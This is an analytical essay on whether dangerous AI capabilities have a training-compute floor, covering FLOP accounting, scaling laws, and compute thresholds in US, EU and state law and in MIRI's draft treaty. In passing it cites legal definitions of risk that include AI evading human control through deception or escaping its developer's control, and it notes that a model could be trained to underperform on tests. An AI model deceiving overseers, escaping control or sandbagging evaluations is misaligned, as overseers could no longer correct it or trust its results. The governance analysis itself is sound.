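# Is There a Compute Floor Below Which Dangerous AI Capabilities Cannot Appear?

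## Training compute and three meanings of a floor

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Governments use it to pick out the models that deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. The measure appeals to governments mostly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets.

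A line like this works only if the models below it can do little harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute thresholds as a first filter but concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks. How much that concession matters depends on whether dangerous capabilities have a compute floor, an amount of training compute below which nobody can obtain them.

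### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of computation done, and FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters (also called weights). It reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens the model reads in training. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, at about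 twice the cost, or 4N. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the total at about 6N per token, so for a whole training run

C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A single A100 would take about 32 years to do that much computation.

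DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only a small part of them on any one token, and N should count only the active ones. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the startup Magic added up the active parameters in DeepSeek's published files and got 48.9 billion. With 33 trillion training tokens, C is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some thirty times GPT-3's figure. The whole increase comes from data, since DeepSeek used 110 times as many tokens as GPT-3 on fewer than a third as many active parameters.

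The estimate is a little low because it leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another. Magic estimates that this is less than half of the total for these models. An error of that size seldom matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

The 6ND formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He regards the other methods in use as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence this produces. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant.

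Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable system. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives a fairly typical account. For each field, such as mathematics or coding, DeepSeek first trained a specialist model on selected examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Finally, it trained one model to imitate all the specialists, which is called distillation.

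Using more compute during inference, when the finished model is run, can also make a model more capable. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash does about as well as V4 Pro on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to write out more reasoning before it answers, although it still trails on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. A count of training compute doesn't include the compute used for that extra reasoning.

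In 2024, the stages after pretraining added little to training compute. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that post-training methods could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Stages that use little compute can have large effects, which is one reason to be wary of treating 6ND as a measure of what a model can do.

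### The scaling law

Pretraining compute does predict loss, the average error of a model's predictions on unseen text. Loss is calculated by averaging, over all the tokens in the text, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred models:

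L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since even it could not always guess the next word. The second term is the error that comes from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the error from having seen only D tokens. Neither resource fully replaces the other. An infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of data would still have a loss of E + B/Dᵇ.

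*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web text, and obtained E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and an exponent of 0.353 for both a and b. For a model with GPT-3's N and D, the parameter term is then 0.056, the data term is 0.133, and the loss is 2.06. (OpenAI used different text, so this is not GPT-3's actual loss.) The data term is larger because the model is too big for its data. If the same 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP were used to train a 52-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the two terms would be equal and the loss would fall to 2.04. That is about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the rule of thumb of 20 from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

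One can also fix the loss and ask for the least compute that reaches it. When the two exponents are equal, the answer is

C = 6 × (4AB/(L − E)²)^(1/a)

For the loss of 2.06 this gives 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 60% of what GPT-3's proportions require. So the scaling law does contain a kind of floor, but it depends on the constants A, B and a, which are specific to a particular architecture, training method and body of text. A better combination of these has different constants and a lower floor.

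A new method's compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. In the example, better proportions alone give a gain of about 1.7. The research group Epoch AI describes such a gain as a leftward shift of the curve that relates compute to capability. It multiplies the gain by the compute actually spent to get "effective compute". In one of Epoch AI's examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than the earlier GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after about the same amount of training compute.

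The formula is also less reliable far from the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on larger runs, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Nobody knows the value of E for the text that the big laboratories care about. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this "unknown floor" among the difficulties Pachocki raised with using loss to set limits on AI development.

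### Why abilities can seem to arrive suddenly

In the C4 fit, ten times more compute, divided well between parameters and data, removes about a third of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left. The curve does not show at what point a model learns to find a software vulnerability.

Part of the explanation is how people score tests. Loss averages over very many small predictions, while a task often counts as done only if every step is right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, with the same chance of error at each. A model that gets 90% of steps right finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to do the whole task. Magic compares base models by loss partly because loss smooths out abilities that would otherwise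 seem to appear suddenly.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises an example from OpenAI's own record. On the company's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. These figures come from different text than C4, so they cannot be compared with the ones above. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

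Ability can also change a great deal while loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them to post-training and reasoning.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm. The term usually refers to substantial help with biological weapons, advanced cyberattack, or automated AI research without human control. Anthropic's safeguards reflect the first two. The company sells one model under two names and reserves Mythos, the version with safeguards adapted to cybersecurity and life-science work, for users in its trusted access programs (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). On the third, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing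 the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in charge.

There is no agreed test score at which any of these begins. Evaluators cannot have a novice build a weapon, so they set exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks and argue about how far the results carry over. The same model may also fail a test when given little time to reason and pass it when given more time or better tools. The harm also depends on factors outside the model, and Heim and Koessler mention the number of malicious actors, how capable and willing they are, and how well society can cope with an attack. A hacking score that is alarming while hospitals run unpatched software may be tolerable once they have patched it.

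Therefore, nobody can check a statement such as "dangerous AI needs at least 10²⁵ FLOP" until it includes an ability, a test and a pass mark.

### Three floors

It also needs to specify the kind of floor. One harmless ability that is easy to measure is predicting unseen, private software code as well as the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro does. DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain that model. In September 2026, Magic reported reaching the same score on Magic's own test with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, about 60 times less compute on these raw figures (Magic's fitted curve gives 48 times). Magic attributes the difference to dozens of changes to architecture, training method and data.

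The from-scratch floor is the least compute with which the best known method, at a given date, produces the ability without help from existing models. For this ability, Magic's run put it at 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP or less. The from-scratch floor has a date attached, and it can only fall unless people forget how to do things. (In practice "from scratch" is a matter of degree, since web text now includes a good deal that earlier models wrote.)

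The follower's floor is the least further training compute needed by someone who can use existing models' outputs or weights. Here it is zero, because DeepSeek has published the weights and downloading them takes no training. A follower who wants a smaller model has to do some training, though perhaps not much. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compact imitation of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities using 3% as much training compute.

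The absolute floor is the least compute with which any possible method could produce the ability, including methods nobody has thought of. Magic's run shows that this floor is no higher than 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP for code prediction. A successful run gives only an upper limit, so no training run can show how much lower the floor might be. Establishing a lower limit would take a proof that covers every possible method.

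Going by the published recipes of mid-2026, the claim that nobody can match V4 Pro's code prediction with less than 10²⁴ FLOP was a fair description of the from-scratch floor. It was false of the follower's floor from the day DeepSeek released the weights. It had always been false of the absolute floor, because Magic's method would have worked before anyone found it. A proof that every learner needs at least 10²² FLOP would establish a permanent floor for from-scratch training, but it would give no protection against someone with a copy of the weights.

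Real cases are often mixed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes post-training. The figure may partly reflect a follower's advantage, because Anthropic already had earlier Claude models, which can write and grade training material. It therefore does not establish that the from-scratch floor for those models' abilities lies below 10²⁶.

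Even in the code example, equal loss does not guarantee equal ability. After brief reinforcement learning, Magic's 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP model solved 31% of a set of unpublished competition mathematics problems, against 65% for the finished V4 Pro. Magic presumes that its competitors used far more reinforcement learning, so the gap may be weak evidence about the base models. Still, the run has not shown that a sixtieth of the compute is enough to match V4 Pro's full abilities.

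### Orders of magnitude

The costs below are based on the two largest runs of Magic's current recipe, which cost about $0.5 million for 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP and $4 million for 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $3 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. They cover only the chip time for one successful run, not salaries, experiments or failed runs, and a less skilled team would pay more. They will also go out of date quickly, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, is Epoch AI's estimate. For 10²⁷ FLOP there are only guesses, such as forum commenter Vladimir Nesov's guess that Anthropic's next pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

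| Training compute | A model of that order | Rough cost of the compute, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | A small test model of Magic's (1.1 × 10²²) | $30,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | GPT-3 (3.15 × 10²³) | $300,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek V4 Flash (2.6 × 10²⁴) | $3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | DeepSeek V4 Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴) | $30 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) | $300 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | None confirmed | $3 billion |

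## The compute thresholds in law and what each assumes

The compute thresholds that governments have enacted so far are filters, meaning that a developer training a model above the threshold must report, test or publish something but may then continue. A cap, by contrast, forbids training above the threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to stop developing superintelligence until it can do so safely, has drafted an international agreement with a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP.

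Filters and caps rest on different assumptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers train 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are above a compute threshold. Five models are dangerous, four above the threshold and one below it. A regulator who tests only the 20 tests 2% of the models and finds 80% of the dangerous ones, so the threshold is a good filter. As a cap, the same threshold would prevent four dangerous models but permit the fifth, so it would fail if one such model were enough to cause a catastrophe.

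A threshold used as a filter only requires compute to correlate with risk, but one used as a cap works only if the dangerous capability takes more compute than the cap allows. For training from scratch, the cap must therefore stay below the from-scratch floor, even as that floor falls. Where strong existing models are available, any limit on further training must also be below the follower's floor.

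| Rule | Line | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with testing and security duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports | Enacted in September 2025 |
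| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The same, plus yearly outside audits | Signed in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports | Federal bill |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training | Proposal |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines "dual-use foundation models" mostly by what they can do. They are large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological,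 radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception.

A developer can't check most of that before training. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for which models had to be reported. Until those were set, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

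Developers above the threshold had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the weights, and how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out flaws and dangerous behaviour. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not require anyone to run these tests, but a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible.

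The order gives no reason for choosing 10²⁶. The threshold was roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so it excluded every model known at the time. Heim and Koessler class it as a threshold above the frontier, meant for models whose abilities nobody has seen yet. They write that a regulator who sets a threshold there should believe that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after post-training.

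The order's biological threshold was a thousand times lower than its general one, so the drafters evidently did not think that one number could mark danger in every field. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, because researchers have not established good scaling laws for them and data quality matters much more than it does for general models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a chemical example, MegaSyn, a model for designing drug molecules. Researchers changed its goal from avoiding toxicity to maximising it, and in less than six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons. The article concludes that in some fields the necessary compute may be so low that a threshold is no practical restriction.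 A regulator would also have to decide how much biological data makes a model "primarily" biological, and then find out how much the developer had used.

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. By then other legislators had borrowed the figure of 10²⁶.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU AI Act also starts from capabilities. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

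The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider whose model is above the threshold may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its training data and number of users. The Act therefore doesn't depend on 10²⁵ being a floor, although a model below the threshold gets this kind of scrutiny only if someone at the Commission notices it.

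The EU also counts more kinds of compute than the American laws explicitly do. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes the compute used for everything done to improve the model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material that another model has written, so a developer who trains a small model on a large model's output should count the compute used to generate that output toward the small model's total.

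The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add two rules of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose, and so falls under this part of the Act, if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Someone who downloads a 10²⁵ FLOP model and trains it for another 10²⁴ FLOP would normally not take on those duties.

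When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, 10²⁵ FLOP was about the level of the best models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Heim and Koessler justify a threshold at the frontier on the grounds that such models might already show warning signs of dangerous abilities, and that governments may want to verify a company's assurance that its model does not. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, they think the threshold should move with the frontier. But the Act also directs the Commission to adjust the threshold for improvements in algorithms. Larger training runs would raise it and better algorithms would lower it, and the Act does not specify which should take priority.

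### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

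A developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". This appears to put even a lightly fine-tuned version of a 10²⁶ FLOP model above the threshold. But the law does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, the definition does not clearly add the large model's compute to the small model's total.

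California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that they wanted to track serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. They assumed that most of the danger would be at the frontier for the time being, and plainly did not regard 10²⁶ as a floor.

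From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition so that it "applies to foundation models at the frontier". It could recommend raising the threshold because the largest training runs keep growing, or lowering it because some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Both reasons concern which models are at the frontier, not how much compute a dangerous ability needs.

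New York's RAISE Act originally defined the models it covered more broadly than California does. The version signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from these by knowledge distillation, according to FRB's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The amended act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, uses California's definition instead. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) counts the same stages of training as California does and has no clause on distillation.

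Distillation is one of the main ways for a follower to gain an ability with little compute. The original definition covered at least some followers, but the amended one excludes any whose own training uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable the resulting model is.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer has met its duties under the act. The Senate's text of the act (Illinois General Assembly) uses California's compute definition word for word, and a developer whose models all fall below the compute threshold needs no audit.

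### Bills in Congress

The leading federal proposals use the same compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text from Representative Lori Trahan's office, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the count includes the original run and any later substantial modification. The bill's lowest tier has no revenue requirement, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, so a laboratory with no revenue would have duties as soon as it exceeded the threshold. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, combines 10²⁶ with a revenue test, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

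A 2025 bill would have made the compute threshold especially hard to change. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to Executive Order 14110. Biden's officials had offered 10²⁶ FLOP as a stopgap when it exceeded the training compute of every known model. By 2026, frontier models fell on both sides of it, with Grok 4 above at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and most of that year's Claude models below. Legislators kept the number even though its original rationale, that every model below it was already familiar, no longer applied.

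### A treaty that would cap training

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, and the treaty's governing body could pause the run. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, however large, and could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The draft allows exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars.

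MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it would rather limit capabilities directly. But no one can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A compute limit can prevent the training run from starting.

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) or even an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws do not give the answer, because they predict loss rather than abilities and hold only for fixed algorithms and data. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, where the right decision is to brake hard.

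MIRI sets its cap below existing models that it does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. It cites DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴. The cap is about a quarter of the first figure, a fifth of the second, and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Part of that margin would disappear before the treaty took effect, which MIRI expected to take one to two years. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster fall. After two years at the slower rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that needed 9 × 10²⁴ when MIRI wrote. That is still well below the largest runs, but it is more than was used for DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, the models MIRI offered as reassurance.

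For this reason, the draft restricts research as well as training. Monitored runs could use only algorithms that predate the agreement, so the from-scratch floor would stop falling if the rules held. Without these limits, a fixed cap loses some of its margin every year.

MIRI describes the remaining risk as two gambles. One is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for anyone to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts. The other is that 10²² FLOP, the most a developer can use without monitoring, is too little even with illegally developed methods. The limit on further training adds a third gamble, about the follower's floor: that nobody can turn an existing model into a superintelligence with another 10²³ FLOP. Since people already have the weights of many strong models, this gamble may be the riskiest of the three.

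Enforcement would be difficult at these levels. The draft would require monitoring of clusters of more than about 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. MIRI calculates that 16 of them would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed they would reach 10²² in about a week, so a group could cross the threshold for monitored runs on a cluster too small to be monitored. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor even clusters of 16. It says it gave ease of monitoring little weight, though it wanted the lower threshold to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

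MIRI's argument is about how to act without knowing where the floor is, and it does not show that the floor is above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 is evidence of what one company achieved with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods it had, but little evidence of what a better method could achieve with a quarter of the compute.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute thresholds as filters, but they begin by conceding that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". Their reason is that training compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. These imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8, and the errors at each step were unrelated, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8³, or about 0.51.

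They think a crude proxy is acceptable if it triggers only limited requirements. Crossing the threshold should lead to reporting, testing and a few precautions, such as better security for the weights. The test results should then determine which further safeguards a developer needs, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be able to drop the precautions. The US Environmental Protection Agency works in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does.

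Compute is also hard to game. With a given set of methods, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model, whereas a developer trying to stay under a benchmark limit may be able to lower the score without making the model less capable. Anyone who can pay for a very large training run can also afford to test the result, and a threshold set at the right level exempts academics and small companies.

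The EU and the American states count compute from training stages after pretraining, whereas Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining only. They gave two reasons: researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pretraining compute, and fine-tuning added little to the total. They also expected that better post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. Their view was reasonable in 2024, but it is much less plausible now if Mowshowitz is right that post-training and reasoning account for nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The legislators were wiser to include the later stages, although adding those stages' FLOP to the total still treats an operation in reinforcement learning as equal to one in pretraining.

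The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the main case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and algorithms can let a smaller training run produce a better model, and post-training and extra inference compute add abilities that pretraining compute doesn't measure. Hooker cites, for example, Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the 6ND formula, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10²³ for Llama, so a threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered only Falcon, the weaker model.

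The seven months between the releases of Falcon and Llama matter because, among models that similar teams train in the same year, more compute usually does mean more ability. A compute filter relies on that correlation when a legislature adopts it, but the law stays in force for years, and a threshold set for old models is then applied to new ones. Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship between compute and ability changes gradually, so regulators can update the number. The record so far is discouraging, since 10²⁶ has passed unchanged from one American bill to the next for three years.

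Defenders of thresholds argue that the other early signals are worse. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, he asked whether the state should look at a system's actual risks instead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon after, in autumn 2024, responds that assessing every model this way would force regulators to require thousands of expensive tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and that many startups could not afford them. The number of users is a poorer guide to a model's abilities than compute is, and nobody knows it until after release.

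Capability tests also have problems as a first signal. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that a developer cannot run them until the model exists, and that evaluators have no standard method, so two competent teams may disagree about the same model. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests. Above all, it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. These are good reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they also weaken the two-stage system Heim and Koessler favour, in which tests decide what happens after the compute filter.

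Lowering the threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but each extra model covered would mean work for its developer and for the regulator. The same article counts two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time of writing.

The essay in Transformer predicts that new dangers will appear first in the models with the most compute, so a regulator who tests those models will get a warning before anyone else has the ability. This is a narrower claim than a general correlation between compute and risk, and it could hold even if much smaller models acquire the same ability a year later. The essay leaves open whether regulators should then raise the threshold as the largest models grow or lower it as smaller models become dangerous, a question behind the 2026 dispute over lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵.

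## How fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling

An ability that first required one of the world's largest training runs can usually be reproduced with a much smaller one a year or two later. Researchers call the yearly fall in required compute "algorithmic progress", although better training data probably accounts for a good part of it. The best-known estimate, which MIRI used for its draft treaty, is that the required compute falls threefold each year. Models released since 2023 suggest a faster rate, perhaps tenfold, but the evidence is so thin that twofold and fiftyfold are both still defensible.

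### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure the rate is to choose a test score and list the models that reach it in order of release, keeping only those that used less training compute than every earlier one. The researcher then plots their training compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly rate.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is equivalent to 10^(12/7.5), or about 40-fold, in a year. This estimate rests on only two models, so a modest error changes it a lot. If Alibaba used half as much compute for the older model as outsiders estimate, the fall is fivefold and the yearly rate is about 13-fold. The newer model also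 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it can use more compute to run than the larger model, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

Aaron Scher of MIRI used this pair to check a larger calculation in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used training compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averages ten tests. The models came out between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher drew a separate line for each of twelve score levels, with two to eight models on each.

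The slopes range from a twofold fall in compute per year to a fall of about 30,000-fold. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, according to the estimates. Grok 3 had used much more compute than that score required, so the steep slope does not mean that training became ten times more efficient in a week.

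Scher averaged the slopes of the lines on a logarithmic scale, using subjective weights that favoured the levels with better data, and got 57-fold a year, which is rounded to 60 in the title. The median slope was 16-fold a year. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The median is the better guide here because it hardly depends on a few unusual models or on the choice of weights.

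Scher's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, lower than the headline figure, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Magic announced its 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP model three weeks before that date, but without an index score, so the run does not settle the prediction.

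Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress, to distinguish it from the rate at which better methods improve the best models. Catch-up includes any help later developers get from earlier models, for example by training on text those models wrote. A catch-up rate therefore describes something between the from-scratch floor and the follower's floor.

### Fitting a formula to performance, compute and date

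The other approach uses all the models at once and tries to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with models from 2012 to 2023 and their loss on standard texts. It found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is the source of the threefold figure. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before companies began to train models to reason at length.

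Loss on old texts is a poor guide to recent models, but most tests of ability are useful for only a year or two before the best models score nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. By fitting the formula to 1,324 scores, they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

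They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

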